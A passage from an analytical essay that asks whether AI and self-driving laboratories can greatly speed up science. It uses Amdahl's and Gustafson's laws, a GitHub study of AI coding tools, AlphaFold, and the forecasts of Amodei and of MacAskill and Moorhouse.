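### Pass-through

Pass-through is the share of a speedup in one step that appears in final output, measured as a ratio of logarithms:

pass-through = ln(final output, as a multiple of before) / ln(the step, as a multiple of before)

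If a step becomes 100 times faster, the pass-through is 0.5 when final output rises tenfold and 0 when output doesn't change. The measure uses logarithms because speedups multiply, so two tenfold gains in a row should count as twice one tenfold gain.

Under Amdahl's law, pass-through shrinks as the speedup grows. In the 100-week project, where campaigns took half the time, a loop 6 times faster made the whole project 1.71 times faster, a pass-through of 0.30. A loop 100 times faster made it 1.98 times faster, a pass-through of 0.15. For a very small speedup, the pass-through would equal the loop share, 0.5. In Jones's model, it would equal the share of research spending that goes to machines, about a third.

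Pass-through is hard to calculate for drugs, because nobody knows what would have happened without the new tools. Dividing the logarithm of the fall in drugs per dollar by the logarithm of the gain in sequencing gives a negative number, which would mean that better sequencing reduced the number of new drugs per dollar, and that is almost certainly false. A useful estimate needs a comparison group that didn't get the tool.

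#### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) makes such a comparison for software, covering more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combines the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that write code alongside the programmer; and agents that take a task and work on it alone.

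The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. Going back a year reduces the risk that people in the comparison group were using AI privately. The study then measured how much more the adopters did at each stage of making software. The last column is calculated from its results.

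| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple | Pass-through from this stage to releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 0.09 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 0.19 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 | |

The most quoted comparison, in the commits row, is a 180% rise in coding activity against a 30% rise in releases. The pass-through is ln 1.3 / ln 2.8 = 0.262 / 1.030 ≈ 0.25. Both percentages are average effects, although MIT Sloan's phrase "up to 180%" could suggest that the ratio compares the most successful developers with average ones. The 180% is the top of a range only in the sense that it covers all three generations of tools, while autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%.

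As with drugs, the speedup depends on the stage at which it is measured. It is 17.3 times for lines of code but 1.3 times for releases. If commits are treated as one step of a project, Amdahl's law implies that this step took 36% of the original time, and that speeding it up alone could make the whole project at most about 1.6 times as fast.

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and prepare each release. They use a model to estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort at each stage. This elasticity of substitution is also 0.25, but it is a different quantity from the pass-through, and the match is a coincidence. It corresponds to a bottleneck parameter θ of −3, a stronger bottleneck than the −1 that Jones uses. Unlike Jones's value, it comes from changes in machines.

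A strong bottleneck in software is surprising. Jones and Oettl both expected AI to do unusually well there because the work needs no physical experiments. Laboratories must also review results, and they have to wait for samples to grow, bake or age. Pass-through could still be higher for laboratory projects that consist mostly of the experimental loop, such as tuning a reaction in an existing plant.

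#### Better tools and actual users

The pass-through from lines of code to releases hardly changed from one generation of tools to the next. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, a pass-through of 0.08. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%, a pass-through of 0.09. Agents raised releases more than autocomplete did only because they raised lines of code so much more.

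More releases also don't necessarily mean that people use more software. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of them, sharply in Apple's. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find the good ones. The data aren't enough to tell which, and this part of the study follows trends over time without a comparison group. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found a similar change in publishing, where language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

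The developer results could overstate the benefit of a tool if programmers adopt it just as they start a busy period. Matching on earlier activity reduces this problem, and Demirer and colleagues found no similar jump when they applied the same method to coding tools without AI. Among other studies of agents, a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) found that agents slowed experienced developers by 19%, while others reported gains of 35–40%. The GitHub data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, which may be reviewed quite differently.

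Extrapolating a pass-through of 0.25 to much larger speedups would be a mistake. Jones's regression would take a lifetime by hand and takes a minute by computer, a speedup of about five million if a lifetime is 40 working years. With a constant pass-through of 0.25, economics would be advancing about 50 times faster than before computers, which nobody claims. The 0.25 comes from a step that produced 2.8 times as much, and a loop that is 100 times faster would probably have a lower pass-through in the same kind of project.

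### AlphaFold and scientists who use AI

AlphaFold is the usual example of AI speeding up science. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, as calling it the equivalent of "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Nobody would have funded the 200 million five-year PhDs this implies, just as no chemist would have made the 10,000 random palladium films in the comparison with Ada's optimiser.

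Blekhman expects a repeat of the productivity paradox that the economist Robert Solow described in 1987, when companies were investing heavily in computers but productivity statistics barely moved. Jones thinks AlphaFold alone has not accelerated the wider problem of drug design very much. Scannell expects AI to have a modest effect because it has advanced most in areas that rarely set the pace of drug research, and because the diseases that still lack good treatments have poor data to train it on. He adds that computer scientists and biologists have worked together on protein folding for seventy years, most of them during the decline.

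These are judgements, not measurements, and it is too early to settle the matter by looking at drug approvals. The main AlphaFold paper appeared in 2021, and a drug project that started then and took the typical 13.5 years would reach the market around 2035. Reaching a preclinical candidate typically takes 4.5 years, so the first projects begun after the paper should have reached that stage by now. Researchers could compare how long this took for proteins whose shapes were known before 2021 and for proteins whose shapes AlphaFold supplied. If AlphaFold speeds up the laboratory stages, the gap between the two groups should have narrowed.

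Scientists also use AI for reading, writing and analysing data. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Hao and colleagues, whose title gives its conclusion: "Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus". To see how both can happen at once, suppose that 100 scientists each write two papers a year, spread over 50 topics. With AI, they write four each, but most of them move to topics with plenty of data, and only 40 topics remain. Each scientist's output has doubled, but the group covers a fifth fewer topics.

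Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a similar result from a study of more than 2,000 college admissions essays. Each additional essay written by a person added more new ideas to the collection than one written by AI, and the gap grew as the collection did. Admissions essays are very different from research papers, but the result shows why measuring one user at a time can miss a loss to the group. Acceleration factors also measure one user at a time. If every battery laboratory used the same optimiser on the same search space, each could report a speedup while they all tested the same recipes.

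### More output or more progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) build a general argument on this difference between the individual and the group. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially without a matching rise in progress, which they call the production-progress paradox. This gap opened before AI tools became common, because universities and funders reward scientists for publishing a lot. Tools that make papers easier to produce could widen it.

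Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that science is better than a market at rewarding truth but worse at adjusting to sudden change. In their view, AI has so far done science more harm than good by overloading many of its processes. Peer review is a likely example, since reviewers have no more hours than before, like the programmers who have to check 2.5 times as many pull requests.

The strongest evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's case would come from a measure of progress that doesn't rise automatically with the number of papers, such as the number of findings that other groups later confirmed and used. Researchers would have to compare fields that adopted AI early with similar fields that adopted it late. If the early adopters published more but had no more confirmed findings, Kapoor and Narayanan would be right about those fields. The A-Lab's disputed compounds show why confirmation matters,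 since a count of the laboratory's first claims would have recorded 41 discoveries.

The decline in output per dollar might have been worse without the new tools, but how much worse depends on how laboratory costs would have grown. Suppose that a drug cost $10 million in 1950, including $3 million for laboratory work, and $1 billion in 2010, when laboratory work was free. If laboratory work would otherwise still have cost $3 million, the tools saved 0.3%. If its cost would have grown as fast as all the other costs, it would have reached about $430 million, and output per dollar would have fallen 143-fold instead of 100-fold. Even in that case, the tools offset only a small part of the decline.

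The reply is stronger if the tools also improved the quality of drug candidates. According to Lubroth's summary of the four causes, clinical success rates stayed flat for fifty years despite the new tools. But companies were moving to harder diseases over that time, so the candidates may have improved even though the rate did not. Researchers could test this by applying old and new laboratory methods to drugs whose effects in patients are already known. If the new methods ranked the drugs more accurately, companies would probably have had a lower success rate without them.

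Another reply is that cheap sequencing let scientists ask new questions, a gain that measures of speed on the old questions would miss. The rise in drugs for rare genetic diseases supports this. One of the FDA's 2025 approvals, Kygevvi, treats a deficiency of a single enzyme. To show that such gains amount to faster progress overall, researchers would have to weigh them by the number of patients helped and how much each one benefits. Scannell thinks nobody can measure healthy years of life gained with any precision, because doctors take years or decades to learn how best to use a new drug.

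The gains may also come late. Scannell borrows an example from David Shaywitz about American factories, where one steam engine used to drive every machine through belts and shafts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the belts, and productivity barely changed. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as companies rebuilt their factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many AI drug companies are still at the large-motor stage. If so, pass-through should rise as laboratories and companies reorganise, even without better tools. The software data don't yet show that, but they cover only 2022 to 2026. At the pace of the factories, the full effect of tools from 2022 would arrive in the 2040s or early 2050s. A forecast of a century of progress in a decade therefore also depends on people reorganising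 their work much faster than factory owners did.

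## Ways to raise the ceiling

The ceiling in Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − p), assumes that a project always needs the same amount of work and that everything outside the loop continues at its old pace. Neither has to be true. A laboratory can run experiments in parallel, learn to need fewer of them, automate more of the project, replace a slow test with a quick one, or share the work with other laboratories. Amodei expects powerful AI to do all of this at once, so his forecast depends on how far each change can raise the ceiling.

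### More experiments at the same time

The best-known reply to Amdahl is Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). His team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on a computer with 1,024 processors and reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. The programs spent 0.4 to 0.8% of their time on steps that had to run in sequence. With those percentages, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

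Gustafson explained the gap by how scientists use computers. When they get a faster machine, they rarely run the old problem in less time. They run a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, in the time they are willing to wait. He therefore held the running time constant and let the amount of work grow:

scaled speedup = (1 − p) + pN

N is the number of processors, and p is the share of the running time they spend working in parallel. With p = 0.9 and N = 100, the formula gives a speedup of 90, while Amdahl's law gives 9.2.

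The same laboratory can have a speedup of 9.2 or 90, depending on whether it uses extra robots to finish a project sooner or to run more experiments. Suppose a team spends 3 days preparing a campaign, and one robot then runs 2,700 experiments at 100 a day, so the project takes 30 days. With 100 robots, the experiments take about six and a half hours and the project takes 3.27 days, which is 9.2 times faster. If the team instead keeps all 100 robots busy for 27 days, they run 270,000 experiments. One robot would have needed 2,703 days for that larger project, including preparation, so the team has done 90 times as much work, but its project still takes 30 days.

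*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) showed that the two formulas are the same law with different definitions of p. Gustafson measures p on the run with many machines, where experiments take 27 of the 30 days, or 90%. Amdahl measures it on the run with one machine, where the larger project would spend 2,700 of its 2,703 days on experiments, or 99.89%. With p at 99.89%, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 90.

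Newspapers missed this distinction at the time. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), national papers ran stories within days of the Sandia team winning a prize and suggested that the team had disproved Amdahl's law. Using the speedup of 90 to predict when a particular drug will arrive would be the same mistake. That figure suits a forecast about a whole field, in which 100 teams can work on 100 diseases.

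The field must also find a good use for the extra experiments. The nanocrystal search space has only 8,000 recipes, so 270,000 experiments would cover it more than 30 times. The paint maker with the poor lamp test gained only half a year of extra paint life from a hundred times as many recipes.

#### Ten rounds of a two-week test

Extra robots help least when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a campaign needs ten rounds in sequence. In each round, a robot takes 10 days to make the samples, which then spend 14 days in a corrosion test. The campaign takes 240 days. With ten robots, making the samples takes one day per round, so the campaign takes 150 days. Even with unlimited robots it takes 140 days, because the ten tests can't overlap.

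The laboratory can get below 140 days only by running fewer rounds, which means choosing more experiments at a time. Say a company wants to know how much cheap filler its coating can contain before the coating fails the test, and the limit could be any of 1,024 amounts. Testing one sample from the middle of the range shows whether the limit is higher or lower, so each round halves the range and finding the limit takes ten rounds. Testing three evenly spaced samples at once cuts the range to a quarter each round, so five rounds are enough.

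| Samples per round | Rounds | Days of testing | Samples in total | Speedup in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 140 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 70 | 15 | 2 |
| 31 | 2 | 28 | 62 | 5 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 14 | 1,023 | 10 |

Testing samples in batches takes more samples because the software picks all of a round's samples before it has any of their results. Cutting a 140-day campaign to 28 days takes about six times as many samples, and cutting it to 14 days takes a hundred times as many. An acceleration factor counts only experiments, so by that measure the 28-day campaign is about six times worse than the 140-day one.

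The filler example is also a favourable case, because the company knew every possible question in advance. If a result in round three suggests an ingredient that nobody had considered, no earlier batch could have included it.

Software in real laboratories often has to choose experiments in batches anyway. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that making a sample can take hours, while measuring it can take anything from seconds (a spectrum) to years (stability in air). When measurement is slow, the software has to propose several rounds before it gets results from the first.

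Published campaigns are good evidence for parallel work when the tests are quick. Gongora's five printers matched the grid's result in half a day, and the A-Lab baked up to 32 samples at once, although this meant giving up tuning the temperature for each recipe. They provide little evidence about long tests, because the laboratories mostly use tests that finish within about a day.

### Fewer experiments

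Some of the people who expect the most from AI accept a limit like Amdahl's. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to 1.2 hours, a speedup of 2.5. The page answers that a more intelligent system would learn more from each experiment, and would also run experiments faster and in parallel.

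One way a laboratory can already learn more per experiment is to start with prior knowledge. An optimiser that began with what the chemists in Shields's online game knew might have erased their early lead. The A-Lab started from published syntheses, which led to most of its successes. This approach works for targets that resemble known compounds, but probably less well for others.

Simulation can remove bad candidates before a robot makes them. In the nanocrystal search space, 80 of the 8,000 recipes are bright enough. Suppose a simulation discards 90% of the recipes but keeps 72 of the 80 good ones. Then 9% of the remaining recipes are good, and choosing at random gives an even chance of finding one within 8 experiments, instead of 69. But if the simulation wrongly discards all 80, experiments on the remaining recipes cannot find one.

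Simulations can also keep candidates that fail, as with the predicted crystals that came out disordered. Canty and colleagues add that laboratories often check last whether a candidate can be made, because this check takes so much computing, even though it eliminates many candidates. The laboratories therefore spend effort on materials that nobody can make.

A laboratory can also transfer what it learned in one campaign to the next. Smart Dope's loop needed four rounds after learning from 150 earlier crystals. If a second campaign on a similar crystal could reuse that data and also finish in four rounds, the average would fall from 154 experiments per campaign to 79. Over ten campaigns, it would fall to 19. The saving shrinks if a new ingredient makes the old data misleading.

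Acceleration factors are direct evidence that software can reduce the number of experiments. But running fewer experiments inside the loop only makes the loop faster and doesn't raise the ceiling. In the 100-week project, where a loop six times faster left 58.3 weeks, halving the remaining campaign time would leave 54.2 weeks. The ceiling rises only if better predictions save work outside the loop, such as two-year durability tests on candidates that would fail. The published factors don't cover those tests.

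### More steps inside the loop

Automating work that people still do raises the loop share, p, and with it the ceiling. The 100-week project has 50 weeks of campaigns and 50 weeks of other work. If machines take over half of the other work and do it six times faster, as they do the campaigns, the project takes 37.5 weeks, a speedup of 2.7. That is more than the old ceiling of 2, which the project would reach only if the campaigns took no time. The new ceiling is 4.

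Labs could automate tasks such as checking results, writing safety plans, ordering supplies and setting up the next campaign. At the A-Lab, checking results would be the obvious place to start.

According to Lee and colleagues, most first-generation self-driving laboratories work in one narrow area, rely on hand-written rules for it, and can't easily exchange parts or data with other systems. They hope for a second generation that can switch between kinds of chemistry with little rebuilding. Some of the hardware for this exists. At the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a mobile robot carries samples between stations that make nanoparticles, prepare them and test them electrochemically. Another group put its equipment for growing cells, preparing samples and analysing them on movable carts, so that it can rearrange the laboratory for a new experiment. Being able to switch also spreads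 the time spent building a laboratory over more campaigns.

People would still have work to do. Canty and colleagues expect users to propose the hypotheses and oversee the learning process, while technicians repair, recalibrate and restock the machines. Some of that work is new, which reduces the time saved. Machines also can't shorten steps that consist of waiting, so a ten-year outdoor paint test would still take ten years if a robot ran it.

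Existing systems are some evidence for this route, since they show that machines can do steps outside the usual loop. The yeast system at Chalmers generated its own hypotheses and experimental plans, and Chemspeed's camera module lets a robot detect errors that a person would otherwise have to find. But there is no record of how long people took to do the same steps, so nobody can calculate how much the loop share has risen, or how close any field is to automating the roughly half of human research tasks that Jones's model requires for a tenfold speedup.

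### Replacing slow tests

The corrosion campaign takes at least 140 days because the same 14-day test runs ten times. Canty and colleagues describe two ways to avoid such waits. A proxy measurement estimates a slow property from a quick one that correlates with it. A digital twin, a detailed model of the experimental system, supplies simulated results until the real ones arrive.

Suppose a one-day proxy replaces the corrosion test in all ten rounds, and the laboratory uses the real test only to confirm the winner. The campaign then takes 24 days instead of 140, a speedup of 5.8, not counting the time needed to make samples. If the winner fails the real test half the time and the laboratory has to start again, the campaign takes 48 days on average and the speedup is 2.9. The proxy saves time as long as its winners pass more than about one time in six.

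Both methods are least reliable for new kinds of materials, where they would be most valuable. A proxy relies on a correlation that researchers measured on known materials, and it may not hold for a new kind. Canty and colleagues say laboratories have to keep updating the proxy with new data, and they warn that a digital twin gradually diverges from the real system. Every update requires some real 14-day tests, though the laboratory can run these alongside the campaign.

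In medicine, the slow tests are mostly trials in patients, which take about eight years including review. Amodei thinks AI could develop cell and animal models, or even simulations, that better predict what happens in people, so that fewer trials fail and companies repeat fewer of them. He considers this particularly important for drugs against ageing, which would otherwise take decades to test. Researchers would need a biological marker that still tracks ageing when they optimise drugs to improve it. The lamp test shows how a marker can become misleading, since the paint with the best score may simply resist heat.

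Genetics has already led to better laboratory tests for single-gene diseases, which is some evidence that scientific progress can improve tests. Self-driving laboratories have provided almost no such evidence so far, because they use the test their designers gave them. They could help to build better tests, though, by measuring a thousand samples with both a quick method and a slow one. This would produce the data needed to judge whether the quick method is a good proxy for the slow one, and the slow tests could all run at once.

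### More laboratories

If testing is the bottleneck, governments and companies could pay for more of it. In August 2025, IFP described two US government programmes for self-driving laboratories, both less than a year old. ARPA-E, an energy research agency, had $40 million for finding new catalysts, and the research office set up under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking, had $100 million for semiconductor materials. IFP wanted the Department of Energy to add an $80 million programme for its national laboratories. It also wanted a consortium of equipment makers, robotics companies, scientists and AI developers to agree on a roadmap. Canada had invested more than $500 million of public and private money. The US launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025.

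A $2.9 million grant funded the development of one laboratory at NC State. At that price, IFP's $80 million would build roughly 28 laboratories, and Canada's investment roughly 170, excluding running costs. If 28 laboratories each worked at the A-Lab's pace, they could attempt 100,000 predicted compounds in about three years, instead of the 80 years one laboratory would need. If 63% of the attempts looked like successes, as at the A-Lab, and a chemist needed one day to check each apparent success, the checking would occupy about 250 chemists for a year.

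Construction time limits the gain from adding laboratories at first. If a laboratory takes 300 days to build and then runs a campaign every 2.5 days, it would finish its first 100 campaigns after 550 days. Ten laboratories built at the same time would finish 100 campaigns after 325 days, only 1.7 times sooner for ten times the construction cost. After that, the ten would complete ten times as many campaigns a year as one laboratory, which is the kind of gain Gustafson described.

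Canty and colleagues compare a few central facilities with a network of smaller laboratories. Central facilities can afford more advanced equipment and specialist staff, and because they serve many users, the time spent building them is spread over more campaigns. But they can be slow to adapt, and may struggle to justify an instrument that only a few users need. Small laboratories are more flexible but harder to coordinate. In a hybrid, a research group would develop its procedure on cheap local equipment, then send the procedure to a central facility.

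Money alone may not produce laboratories quickly. Developers need to understand both chemistry and robotics, which universities usually teach in separate departments. Canty and colleagues also describe a vicious circle in which groups need large investments to build systems relevant to industry, but few existing systems are relevant enough to attract that money. They think support has to come from outside this circle, and public programmes are an obvious source.

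SAMPLE is the best evidence for sharing laboratories, because its software ran experiments remotely at Strateos. It also shows a drawback of sharing, since shipping delays paused the project for 2.5 months. Speedups from individual laboratories don't show how well a network of a hundred would work, or whether many of them would test the same recipes.

### Amodei's argument from rare discoveries

Amodei's case for compressed progress relies more on better ideas than on faster loops. He starts with an example from economics, in which an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. He similarly asks how much extra intelligence would help with a task, and what else limits progress on it. The other limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

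He then argues that these limits constrain biology less than they seem to. Perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. His examples include gene sequencing, advanced microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells. These discoveries are powerful because they overcome the complexity and poor data that slow other research.

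He gives three reasons to think that talent, rather than lengthy experiments, limits how often these discoveries happen. A small number of researchers make most of them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. And successful projects often began as small side efforts without much funding. He also thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them at once. He concludes that people or AI systems who are better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds more.

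In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei argues that limits other than intelligence matter most at the beginning. Over time, he expects AI to get around them, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells, building instruments that collect the missing data, or improving the clinical trial system, though the laws of physics stay fixed. He still doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments and new equipment take time and have to go through several versions.

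#### How strong the argument is

Lockwood calls the point about repeat discoverers "a powerfully compelling argument" in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, a set of notes on the essay, but other explanations also fit the pattern. A researcher who makes one major discovery usually gets more money, better students and newer instruments, which help with the next. A list of successes also leaves out people who connected known facts just as cleverly but turned out to be wrong. Amodei himself says lack of support from other scientists delayed many discoveries by years, and gives mRNA vaccines as an example. In those cases somebody already had the idea, so more intelligence would have made a difference only if it had also helped persuade funders.

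The share of progress that comes from major discoveries also matters. If it is half, and AI makes these discoveries ten times more frequent while everything else continues as before, overall progress is 5.5 times faster. Amodei gets to 10 because he believes that most other progress follows from the major discoveries and would speed up with them. But the follow-up work includes many slow steps. He notes that CRISPR needed years of improvements in accuracy and in targeting the right cells, both necessary for safe use in humans.

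He thinks a drug that worked very well could go from start to finish in about a year, and points to the COVID vaccines, which regulators authorised in nine months. An ordinary drug project takes about 13.5 years, so a century has room for seven generations of drugs in which each builds on the last. At one year per generation, seven would take seven years, which fits his window of five to ten years and explains why he doubts that a single year would be enough.

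The vaccines are a favourable example because they had a large effect, and in a pandemic it takes only months to see who falls ill. A trial of a drug that slows a disease over ten years can't measure the benefit that quickly without a reliable early marker, so the forecast again depends on better tests.

Critics disagree with Amodei in both directions. He mentions the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who worry that real-world data and social factors limit progress so much that superhuman intelligence would add little, though he doubts that either fully holds this view. Scannell objects more specifically that AI has advanced most in the parts of drug research that rarely limit the pace of that research. Some readers instead think the essay is too cautious, because AI systems would keep improving far beyond the best humans and could direct humanlike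 robots to run experiments much faster. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI probably will keep improving itself, but that the other limits would make the extra intelligence less and less useful.

Results from self-driving laboratories are not evidence for the central claim about rare discoveries. A loop that searches a fixed list of recipes can't produce the idea that a bacterial defence system would make a good gene editor. The AI co-scientist's hypothesis that cf-PICIs spread by taking tails from different viruses is closer to relevant evidence, since it joined facts from separate papers, as the insight behind CRISPR gene editing did. But it is one success on a much smaller question, and it came from a language-model system without a laboratory.

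### Forethought's argument from abundant thinking

In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the ten-million-fold growth in research effort in their conservative scenario would be enough for more than 300 years of technological progress if research required only thinking. They accept that it also requires physical work, equipment and experiments that must be done in sequence, and that extra thinking becomes less and less useful if those don't grow as well.

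They give three reasons to expect a century of progress in a decade anyway. Fields that need few experiments can make up for those that need many. AI systems would have advantages that no person has, such as expertise in many fields at once and the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes to work on one problem. And if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth using millions of years of AI labour to design the best ones and analyse every result. Researchers could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. People, perhaps with AI managers, would move into running experiments, and robots would take over later.

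To allow for slow experiments, they raise the increase in research effort tenfold, from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. How much this helps depends on the bottleneck parameter, θ. Suppose thinking and experiments are equally important and experiments don't improve. At θ = 0, a 1,000-fold increase in thinking makes progress 32 times faster, and a 10,000-fold increase makes it 100 times faster. At θ = −1, the value Jones uses, both increases make progress about twice as fast, and the extra tenfold adds only roughly 0.1%. If Jones is right about θ, no amount of extra thinking can make up for slow experiments.

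The argument about better experiments is stronger because it doesn't require thinking to replace experiments. At θ = −1, with unlimited thinking, progress would be ten times faster if experiments became five times more productive. The median acceleration factor of 6 would be enough to achieve this if it applied to every experiment in research.

Keeping up that pace is harder because each advance makes the next one more difficult. In the earlier calculation, a century of progress in a decade required research to become 109 times more productive, which would require experiments to become about 55 times more productive. If better choices made experiments 6 times more productive, the world would still need about nine times as many experiments, or experiments that ran nine times faster.

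MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to provide much of that increase. AI systems would design the robots and manage the people who built the first ones. Robots would then build more robots, laboratories and power plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start because people have to help build the first general-purpose machines. If that stage took five years, half the decade would pass before the extra experiments began.

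Self-driving laboratories show that software can choose experiments several times better than random search does, at least within a fixed search space, and that robots can run some of the extra experiments without much help. They don't yet show that a factor of 6 carries over to experiments on animals or patients. In a clinical trial, nine times as many experiments would mean recruiting nine times as many patients.
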